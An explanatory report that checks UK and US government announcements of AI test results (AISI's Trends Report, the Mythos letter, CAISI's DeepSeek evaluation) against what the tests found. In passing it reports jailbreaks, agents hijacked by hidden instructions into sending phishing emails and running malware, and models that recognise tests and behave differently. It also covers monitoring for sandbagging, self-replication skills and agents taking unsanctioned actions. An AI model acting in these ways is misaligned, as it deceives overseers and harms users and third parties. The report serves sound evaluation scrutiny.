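# How AI evaluation results are misdescribed in government announcements

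## What does an AI evaluation establish, and how does its result reach an announcement?

An AI evaluation is a structured test that yields a result about an AI system's abilities, safeguards or effects under stated conditions. Governments run some of these tests themselves and use results from tests run by others. They report the results to the public or a legislature in press releases, fact sheets, ministers' quotations, letters and bills. This report calls any official text that does so an announcement. Most readers of an announcement never open the test report, so they know the test only from the announcement.

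An evaluator is the body that designs and runs a test. It is often the company that built the system, but it can also be a contractor, an outside research organisation or a government institute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The government's founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system "safe".

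Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assesses the systems of the United States and its adversaries.

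### Kinds of evaluation

The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model faces the same questions and a computer usually marks the answers, so benchmarks are easy to run and good for comparing models. A score is much weaker evidence of what will happen outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, reports that language models retrained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were close to those of more reliable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap between test results and real-world behaviour for AI agents, systems that carry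 out multi-step tasks on their own, and adds that some frontier models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, CAISI recommended benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and accepted that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

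In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise act as attackers, sometimes with the help of software. They may look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Finding one shows that a weakness exists, but finding none shows much less, because the outcome depends on who was on the team, how many rounds of attack they had and what tools the model could use. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline, which is the person, system or earlier result against which evaluators compare a score. Without a baseline, even a successful attack doesn't show how much the model added to what a determined person could already find with a search engine.

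Some evaluations use human participants to measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. The evaluator gives some people the system, leaves a control group without it, and compares how the two groups do. Researchers call this a human uplift study, though some of these studies find no uplift. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of running them. The interviews covered 16 studies, which ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. All but one were randomised trials, so a difference between the groups is probably an effect of the AI. That effect was measured only for those participants, that task and that version of the model. Even then, the comparison can be compromised, because developers update models in the middle of a study and members of the control group can use a chatbot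 on their own. One interviewee complained that readers conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few years' practice. A safety decision often depends on how people would do after that practice, which the study doesn't measure. The method is still being developed, and NIST, the American standards institute, opened its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment only in November 2026.

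A trial of a deployed tool tests it in ordinary work. An organisation gives an AI assistant to its staff, or a camera system to its officers, and records what happens. Unlike a benchmark, a trial takes place in a real setting, but the evaluator has much less control. Workloads change and keen staff volunteer first, and without a comparison group the evaluator cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of these. If the trial relies on self-reported savings, the result is users' own estimate of the time they saved, which can be wrong even when it is sincere.

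### From score to announcement

In a hypothetical test, a developer builds 20 simulated computer networks and gives its new model one attempt to break into each, with nobody defending them. The model breaks into 12. The developer's previous model broke into 8 of the same 20, and that score is the baseline. The developer gives the results to a government institute, which publishes them.

The raw results are logs of every command the model issued. The developer's engineers keep these logs, and few other people read them. They show how close the model came to succeeding on the eight networks where it failed.

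Researchers then write a technical report, which may run to dozens of pages. It can include the model version, the tools and time the model had, the outcome of each task and the uncertainty in the total. But the report may leave out some of these details, and a press officer cannot then restore them. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often omit key methods because of safety concerns. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may rest on implicit assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

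A test this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 20 networks are a fair sample of similar ones, 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The new model's lead over the old one is even less certain. In the case most favourable to that lead, the new model broke into the same eight networks as the old one and four more. If the two models were equally able, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any network where their results differed, and the same model would succeed on all four one time in eight. A careful evaluator would call the lead suggestive and ask for more tasks.

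The same researchers usually write the executive summary, perhaps with a manager's edits. In a page or two, it can include the score, the baseline and the main caveat, but the interval and the task list tend to be left out. Communications staff write the press release, normally from the summary, and policy officials comment on it. A few hundred words can still include the score, the comparison, a sentence on limits and a link to the full report. A press officer or adviser often drafts the minister's quotation for the release, and the minister approves it. The quotation is two sentences long and has room for one claim, generally about what the result means for the country.

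Journalists work from the release, often in a hurry, and an editor who may have read only the story writes the headline. A legislator's staff may have only the news report in front of them when they draft a letter or a bill. A letter can include footnotes, but a bill's findings clause, which sets out the facts that justify the bill, may describe a test in one sentence without citing a source. That sentence can remain there long after a newer model has made the result out of date.

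Not every result passes through all of these stages, and the order varies. For example, a minister may speak from a private briefing before the technical report is public. But each writer usually works from the previous writer's text rather than from the logs.

### What counts as a distortion

A distortion is a difference between an announcement and the evaluation it describes that would mislead a reasonable reader about what the test found or who found it.

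This report borrows the concept of the reasonable reader from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, which investigates how public bodies use figures in public, including figures from AI trials. OSR's *Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis* apply to ministers, special advisers and press officers, and cover press releases, speeches and interviews. OSR does not regulate the content of government research, but it may investigate how officials use that research in public.

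OSR has revised its definition of a misleading statistic twice since 2020. The current version, in *A new definition*, covers statements that are accurate in themselves but unsupported by the wider evidence. For example, suppose interest rates fell from March to April but remain higher than at the start of the year. "Rates reduced from March to April" is correct. "Rates are falling" could mislead, because it rests on a single month. "Rates are at an all-time low" is materially wrong. The term "distortion" covers both misleading and wrong statements, because both leave the reader mistaken.

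Leaving out one word can change what an announcement claims. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, claimed to have cleared the backlog of asylum decisions by the end of 2023, but OSR points out that 98,345 applications were awaiting an initial decision on 31 December. The Home Office's press release supported a narrower claim, about the "legacy" backlog.

The definition does not depend on motive. OSR considered judging what a speaker intended but rejected the idea as "difficult, subjective and likely to lead to unnecessary controversy". That seems right for AI results too, because a hurried cut and a deliberate one can produce the same sentence, and an outsider can check only the sentence.

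Some differences between an announcement and an evaluation are harmless. For example, an announcement can fairly give the score as "12 of 20 simulated networks" and omit the wording of the prompts if learning the wording later would not change what a reader thinks of the finding. People will sometimes disagree about whether an omission is fair, because they have to guess how readers would react.

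Choosing among true findings is a separate matter. A government may announce one result out of thirty for self-serving reasons, and OSR might object because it looks at the wider evidence. But the choice distorts the evaluation only when the omitted findings change the meaning of the announced one. For example, a government might announce that a model refused every harmful request in plain English when the same report found that a simple jailbreak worked every time.

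Sometimes the test itself is flawed. If a model saw the answers during training, its score is too high. An official who accurately reports that score and its conditions repeats the error, but the evaluator is responsible for it.

### Five points of comparison

Distortions come to light when someone lays the announcement beside the evaluation and puts the same five questions to both:

1. Who ran the test?
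2. What did they test?
3. On what sample, and under what conditions?
4. Compared with what?
5. With what stated limits?

Any reader of a test result needs much the same information. The researcher David Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, puts first what was done, by whom and how, because changing the model version or prompt can change the score. He is equally wary of "human level" baselines, because the humans may be domain experts or undergraduates and may not have had enough time. Asking what the evaluators tested helps reveal when a result on a narrow task is presented as a broad ability, the main problem discussed in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025).

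An accurate sentence about the invented test would be: "In a test run by its developer, the new model broke into 12 of 20 simulated, undefended networks, against 8 for the company's previous model, though 20 tasks are too few to be sure that it is better." At about 40 words, it is short enough for a press release and answers all five questions. Each of the shorter sentences below fails on one of them.

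| Distorted sentence | Point it breaks | What the evaluation supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Government testing found that the new model broke into 12 of 20 simulated networks." | Who ran the test | The developer ran it. The institute published the results. |
| "The new model can break into most company networks." | What they tested | The networks were simulations. |
| "In extensive testing, the model succeeded 60 per cent of the time." | Sample and conditions | There were 20 tasks, with one attempt at each and no defenders. |
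| "The model outperforms human hackers." | Compared with what | The baseline was an older model. No person took the test. |
| "The results prove that the new model is more dangerous than the last." | Stated limits | The lead could be chance. |

Real sentences often combine several errors. "Government experts have proved that AI now hacks company networks better than people do" misstates the evaluator, the task, the baseline and the limits. Other sentences are harder to classify. It is accurate to say that the new model solved 50 per cent more tasks than its predecessor, because it solved 12 and the predecessor solved 8. The percentage is a fair simplification when it appears with both counts, but alone in a headline it would make most readers picture a gain much larger than four tasks.

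An announcement can also make a model sound safer than the evaluation showed. Suppose the model had broken into none of the 20 networks and a minister announced that it had "passed" its safety tests. The test had no pass mark, and failing one attempt at each of 20 simulated tasks is weak evidence that the model would fail at another task with more time or better tools.

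## Did the UK government's announcement of its frontier AI tests match the test report?

On 18 December 2025 the British government published three texts about the same tests. The longest was the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute's first public account of its findings from two years of testing more than 30 frontier systems. The other two were a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and a short page of questions and answers, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Most of the numbers in the press release were right. Its most striking figure, a 40-fold improvement in safeguards, was calculated correctly but covered far less than the wording suggested.

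The factsheet gave no test results, so it has little to check against the test report. In it, the government explained why it was publishing the report, how it would use the findings and what it was doing about AI risks. The release's notes to editors listed the factsheet, but journalists could not have used it to check any numbers.

The Trends Report is a summary in which AISI pooled results from several kinds of evaluation, including automatically marked tasks, red-teaming and studies with human participants. AISI did not name any models or companies, and it withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders can therefore compare the release only with AISI's account of the tests.

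| Press release | Trends Report | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. | The same figures | Match |
| Models complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, against below 5 per cent two years earlier. | The same figures | Match |
| Systems outperform PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests. | The same finding | Match |
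| The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold "between model generations". | One pair of systems, tested on biological misuse only | Distortion |
| An expert-level cyber task requires "up to 10 years of experience". | Typically more than 10 years | Error |
| The length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every eight months. | Eight months is an upper bound | Missing limit |
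| AI helps non-experts succeed at lab work that was previously out of reach. | Novices can succeed with a model's help; no figures | Stronger than the published evidence |
| No model showed "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". | No evidence of two specific behaviours arising spontaneously | Distortion |
| These were controlled tests, not a prediction. | The same caution | Match |

The government presented the matching claims well. For cyber and software tasks, it gave both the old and new scores, so readers could see how low the starting point was. On scientific knowledge, it avoided an easily misread figure in AISI's own summary, which put models "up to 60%" above the expert baseline. That percentage is relative to the experts' score, which was 38 per cent on the biology questions, so a model 60 per cent better scores about 61 per cent. Many readers would have assumed a higher score.

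### The 40-fold improvement

A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. According to the release, the time AISI's red-teamers took to find one had "increased from minutes to several hours between model generations", which was "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and over 7 hours for another, which is about 42 times as long. The announcement described this as a difference "between model generations", which most readers would take to mean between a model and its predecessor, or perhaps between the whole field then and now. The AI Security Institute had compared two leading systems released six months apart, and it did not say that the same company made both.

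That matters because AISI found very large differences between companies at any one time. Even among very recent releases, basic methods that anyone could find got past some systems' defences, while specialists needed many hours to get past others. AISI attributed this mostly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. So a big gap between two systems may have little to do with their release dates.

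The test also covered only requests related to biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended domains. AISI found much less progress in other domains, in certain systems and in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It warned that safeguard progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on what is measured. In a separate analysis of a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with differences in capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The relation would probably be stronger if each new generation reliably brought better safeguards. AISI also published only one time measurement for each of the two systems, so nobody can tell how much the ratio would change with another expert or a second attempt.

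Across three documents, the wording shifted gradually from a difference between two models to a change in one thing over time. In the report's executive summary, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote of "a 40x difference in expert effort" between two models. Its blog post of the same day, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, called this a 40x "increase" but still mentioned the two models, the six months and the biological domain, and added that "this progress is not universal". The release called it an "improvement" and left out those conditions.

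Just before the figure, the government did warn that every system remained vulnerable to "some form of bypass" and that protection varied across companies. The point about companies is accurate, but "some form of bypass" is too mild. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The government also defined safeguards as protections that "make sure AI behaves as intended". AISI had tested something narrower, barriers that stop users from getting harmful help, and a model with excellent barriers could still do things nobody asked it to do.

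The announcement had room for an accurate sentence, such as "An expert needed over 7 hours to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for a system released six months earlier, but progress elsewhere was uneven."

Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, published the same day, broadened the claim further. It followed the release closely and repeated its broad definition of safeguards, but reported that the time had risen "across multiple model generations", when the comparison covered only two systems. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* drew on the full report and left out the 40-fold figure. It described jailbreaking as getting harder over time, but added that robustness "varies wildly" and that open-weight models had seen less progress.

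The optimism came from AISI as well as the press office. AISI's own heading was "Model safeguards are improving", and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, told reporters that the trend was "a really positive story". But the release left out the evidence that the trend was patchy.

### Expertise and speed

The announcement's error about experience makes the models look weaker than AISI found them to be. AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Tasks that need three to ten years are in the "practitioner" tier, and the expert tier begins at ten. The government described an expert-level achievement as needing "up to 10 years" of experience, which matches the practitioner tier instead. Computer Weekly repeated the error.

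AISI based the doubling time on human experts' estimates of how long each of its cyber tasks would take a skilled person. For each model, AISI then worked out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI gave the doubling time as roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could be shorter and progress faster.

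The release left out the bound, but so did AISI's executive summary, and a press officer working from the summary would not have seen it. The summary also stated loosely that "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The government was more careful here and limited the claim to the duration of "some cyber tasks", but ministers dropped that restriction when they updated the figure four months later.

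### Non-experts in the laboratory

According to the release, AI was helping non-experts succeed at lab work that "would previously have been out of ...". AISI had published two findings relevant to this claim.

The first comes from a comparison of non-experts writing protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. One group used frontier models and the other used only the internet. The group with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The effect is substantial even at the low end of that range, but the comparison covered only writing protocols, not carrying them out.

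The second finding does concern lab work. AISI wrote that in its "internal studies", novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not give the number of participants, their success rate or any result for people working without a model. Without that last result, readers cannot tell whether the work was out of reach before. The heavier users may also have been more determined people who would have done better anyway. AISI said that it aimed to release more of these results, so the government may have had better evidence than it published. The published evidence does not support the claim that the work would "previously have been out of reach".

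Transformer went further than the government here, even though its reporter had the full report. It wrote that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. AISI had reported that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 4.7 times as high with AI. If 20 per cent of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54 per cent for the group with AI, less than three times as high. Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory, but AISI had only checked a selection of AI-written protocols there, to see whether its marking scheme was sound.

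### What the models did unprompted

The Trends Report records one of its steepest rises in the skills a model would need to self-replicate, or make working copies of itself on other computers. AISI tests these skills with simplified tasks. On 11 of the 20 tasks in its benchmark, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI put these scores in its executive summary and made self-replication one of its five key findings.

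The release does not mention self-replication, referring only to "early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments". Few readers would guess what "capabilities linked to autonomy" meant, and "early signs" understates a score that rose from under 5 to over 60 per cent in about two years. There are still reasonable grounds for leaving the scores out. AISI judged that current models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions because they struggled with the later steps, and "60 per cent" without that context could easily have frightened people needlessly.

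The release's next sentence, "No models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour", is harder to defend. AISI said only that it had not yet found evidence of two specific behaviours, models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate and models spontaneously attempting to sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. To look for sandbagging, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose. It did find a few cases in which models noticed they were being tested and acted differently, and it accepted that its monitors might miss some sandbagging.

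The government presented this as a finding that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any test, which the rest of the Trends Report contradicts. Every system gave harmful answers once AISI had found a jailbreak, and some malicious requests got a direct answer without one. The drafter may have meant behaviour that was both harmful and spontaneous, which would be much closer to AISI's finding, but the release used "or", and Computer Weekly repeated the wording. The claim is also out of date, because in August 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that newer AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

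### The stated limits

Near its end, the release includes caveats that many announcements lack. The government wrote that the report was neither a forecast nor a measure of AI's current real-world risks, and that the results came from controlled tests. This matches the Trends Report, which warns that success on test tasks may not carry over to real situations where cost, delay and integration get in the way.

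AISI also said it may have underestimated what the models can do, because it often could not retrain them, did not give them as much computing power as they could use and did not always build custom software around them. Improving that software for one leading model raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The release does not mention that the results might understate the danger, although it explains why they might overstate it. It also says the report showed "precisely" what the most advanced systems could do.

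### The ministers' letter about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

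In *AI cyber threats* (2026), a letter to business leaders sent a week after Anthropic's announcement, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". AISI's published evaluation had called Mythos "a step up". It described "continued improvement" on the hidden-text exercises and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, so "substantially" is fair for the second result but strong for the first. A week after that letter, Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation and credited AISI with finding Mythos "incrementally more capable". Telecoms executives who received both letters were given two different descriptions of the same finding, and neither adverb appears in AISI's published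 evaluation.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The ministers did not mention these limits. The omission probably did little harm, because they asked businesses to take the basic precautions that AISI recommended, which are the ones that separate a well-defended company from the networks in the test. The ministers were also right to expect similar models from other companies. Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

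The letter's other number is a clearer distortion. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that, in AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", rather than every eight as before. The eight-month figure in the Trends Report was only about cyber tasks. The length of the tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every eight months or faster.

AISI's evaluation of Mythos does not include the four-month figure or any other doubling time. The figure may well have come from a private briefing, and it is plausible for cyber tasks. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's later account that the doubling time for those tasks had fallen to under five months by February and that newer models were improving faster still. AISI published its own post on the trend in May, after the ministers' letter.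 *Updates on AISI's work* lists that post as describing a doubling "every few months" in "our narrow cyber suite". Another post listed there concerns the computing power that evaluators allow a model during a test. Raising that allowance changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so even the figure for cyber tasks depends on how much computing power the evaluator allows.

Leaving out the unit makes the growth rate hard to interpret. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every eight months grows less than threefold. If the quantity is task length, a model that can handle a one-hour cyber task today could handle an eight-hour one next year, and a security team can plan for that. If it is "frontier model capabilities", eightfold growth has no clear meaning, and a reader may assume that the same rate applies to medicine or law. Ministers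 had attributed the four-month doubling to AISI without citing a source, but the trade association techUK then told its members that "AISI's latest report found" it.

### The Prime Minister's statement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a committee of MPs an assessment he had received from AISI the day before and read out its conclusion. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he said AISI believed, but was still "highly uncertain", that AI could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it if development went on as it was. His statement matched the assessment because it kept AISI's qualification in full, although omitting it would have made the warning sound more urgent.

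The written announcement was a little firmer. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, omits the words "highly uncertain". In its main text, Burnham is still reported as saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" a point at which AI develops with little or no human involvement, but in his prepared quotation he says without a hedge that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of the same day included the possibility that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Someone who read only the announcement would know that AISI was worried but not how unsure it was.

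The announcement was more accurate about who had done the measuring. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the letter in which AISI's directors gave its assessment, drew much of its evidence from other organisations. The fullest summary is in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), an unsigned German blog post, so its details deserve some caution. It lists OpenAI's figures on how much work its researchers hand to AI agents, Anthropic's figure that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development, and an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that models are improving about twice as fast as before. AISI's own tests supplied other evidence, including the finding that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs.

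Burnham's office said his view came from conversations with both AISI and the leaders of AI companies, which reflects that mixture. Woollacott instead described Burnham's comments as based on research from AISI, so a reader would naturally assume that the government had measured everything he described. Readers could check this, because Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter that same afternoon.

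## What did the US government say its tests of Chinese AI models showed, and what did they measure?

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. CAISI compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

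The government announced the results in a NIST press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its figures are mostly sound, but several claims based on them are too broad. The claim about cost is based on only one American model, and the release gives no figure to support its claim that DeepSeek lags in adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conclusion that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" goes well beyond what CAISI tested.

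The release becomes more accurate further down. It opens with the statement that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost, security and adoption", then quotes Lutnick. The comparisons behind these statements appear only in the key findings, near the end. The email bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers contained little beyond the opening statement.

### Performance

According to the release, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". The release did not say whether this was a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model includes scores that show which it was, though they cover only eight of the performance benchmarks and leave out GPT-5-mini.

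| Benchmark (percentage of tasks solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
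| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

On the software benchmark, Opus 4 solved 66.7 per cent of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 per cent. The gap is 12 percentage points, or 22 per cent more tasks, so the release's figure is a relative difference. On the two cyber benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80 per cent more tasks than V3.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, an account of the full technical report, gives the range as 20 to 80 per cent. The government announced the bottom of that range for both domains, which made the American lead in cyber tasks look much smaller than it was.

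Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" is a fair description of GPT-5's cyber scores but a poor one of the knowledge scores, where the best American model led by 1.2 points on one benchmark and 5.5 on the other. It also groups together American models whose results differed. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss on six, though it trailed gpt-oss on cyber tasks. Gpt-oss was the only American model tested that had downloadable weights, so it is the obvious comparison for a developer who wants to run a model on their own machines.

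Lutnick was more careful on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepSeek was far behind, "especially in cyber and software engineering", where CAISI had found the largest gaps. The trade publication MeriTalk overstated the comparison. It reported that three DeepSeek models had fallen behind four American ones "across almost every benchmark", but CAISI had compared only the best model on each side.

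### Cost

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them to finish a task, so CAISI compared what models cost to do the same work. It found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini.

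CAISI picked a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance. According to Daily Security Review, the full report explained this choice and acknowledged its limits, but the release omits both. The release's heading for the finding states that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", with both groups in the plural. The opening sentence omits even "comparable" and states that DeepSeek lags behind American models on cost. A reader would assume that DeepSeek was also more expensive than GPT-5 and Opus 4, but the release gives no costs for those models or for gpt-oss.

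The cost finding also went out of date quickly. CAISI used the prices that companies charge for access through their own servers, and CryptoRank reported that DeepSeek had recently released newer models with similar performance at less than half the old price. If a task cost $1 with V3.1 and 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, a DeepSeek model at half V3.1's price would cost 50 cents, assuming it used about as many tokens, and the ranking would reverse. CAISI could hardly have tested models released as it was finishing its report, but the press office could have given the date of the prices.

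CryptoRank also objects that anyone can run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware without paying DeepSeek. That is true, but the hardware and electricity may well cost more than DeepSeek's fees, depending on usage.

### Adoption

The release says that DeepSeek lags in adoption and that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Both can be true, because a company that grows that much from a small base can still be far behind. But the growth figure is the only adoption figure in the release, and it doesn't show how widely the models are used.

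Later, in its December evaluation, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a tenth as many first-month downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. This means gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, so the claim about adoption was probably right, at least for that pair.

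Downloads are a rough measure of use. One download may serve thousands of people or nobody, and GPT-5 and Opus 4 cannot be downloaded. The pattern is also different for Chinese models in general. According to CryptoRank, the full report found that Hugging Face had more modified models based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined.

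### Security and censorship

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails, documents and web pages that an AI agent reads as it works. An agent that follows those instructions instead of its user's has been hijacked. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

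The announcement handled most of this well. It named the DeepSeek model, limited the comparison to American frontier models and stated that everything happened "in a simulated environment". But it left out the rates. A ratio of 12 could mean 60 per cent against 5, or 1.2 per cent against 0.1, and a business would respond very differently to each. The gap seems to have been large in absolute terms. Daily Security Review reported that, in one set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model produced none.

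The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret because the government gave both rates. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker against that technique. It is weaker evidence of how the models would compare against a determined attacker, since the UK's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

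Both security findings omit the fact that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The results therefore apply to people who run the models themselves. An online service can add filters to a model's inputs and outputs, so someone using DeepSeek's app might get different results, better or worse.

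For the censorship test, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The release again gives a ratio without the rates. Ticong puts them at about 5 per cent for DeepSeek in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. An English-speaking user would therefore see these narratives about twice as often with DeepSeek as with an American model, but still rarely. The release's heading, that DeepSeek's models "advance" the party's narratives, would lead most readers to expect a higher rate.

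### "Relying on foreign AI is dangerous"

Lutnick presented his warning about foreign AI as something the evaluation "shows". The only foreign models CAISI had tested were DeepSeek's, so its results could not show anything about foreign AI as a category. A supporter also generalized from DeepSeek to a larger group, telling Axios that the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert".

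The results justified a narrower warning. An organisation that gives a DeepSeek-based agent access to email or passwords takes a bigger risk than it would with GPT-5, unless it adds its own protections. The censorship result is a reason not to rely on the models for Chinese history. Jailbreaking matters less to an organisation using the models, because it mostly harms third parties. Weak cyber scores don't endanger users, and they are reassuring from a security official's point of view.

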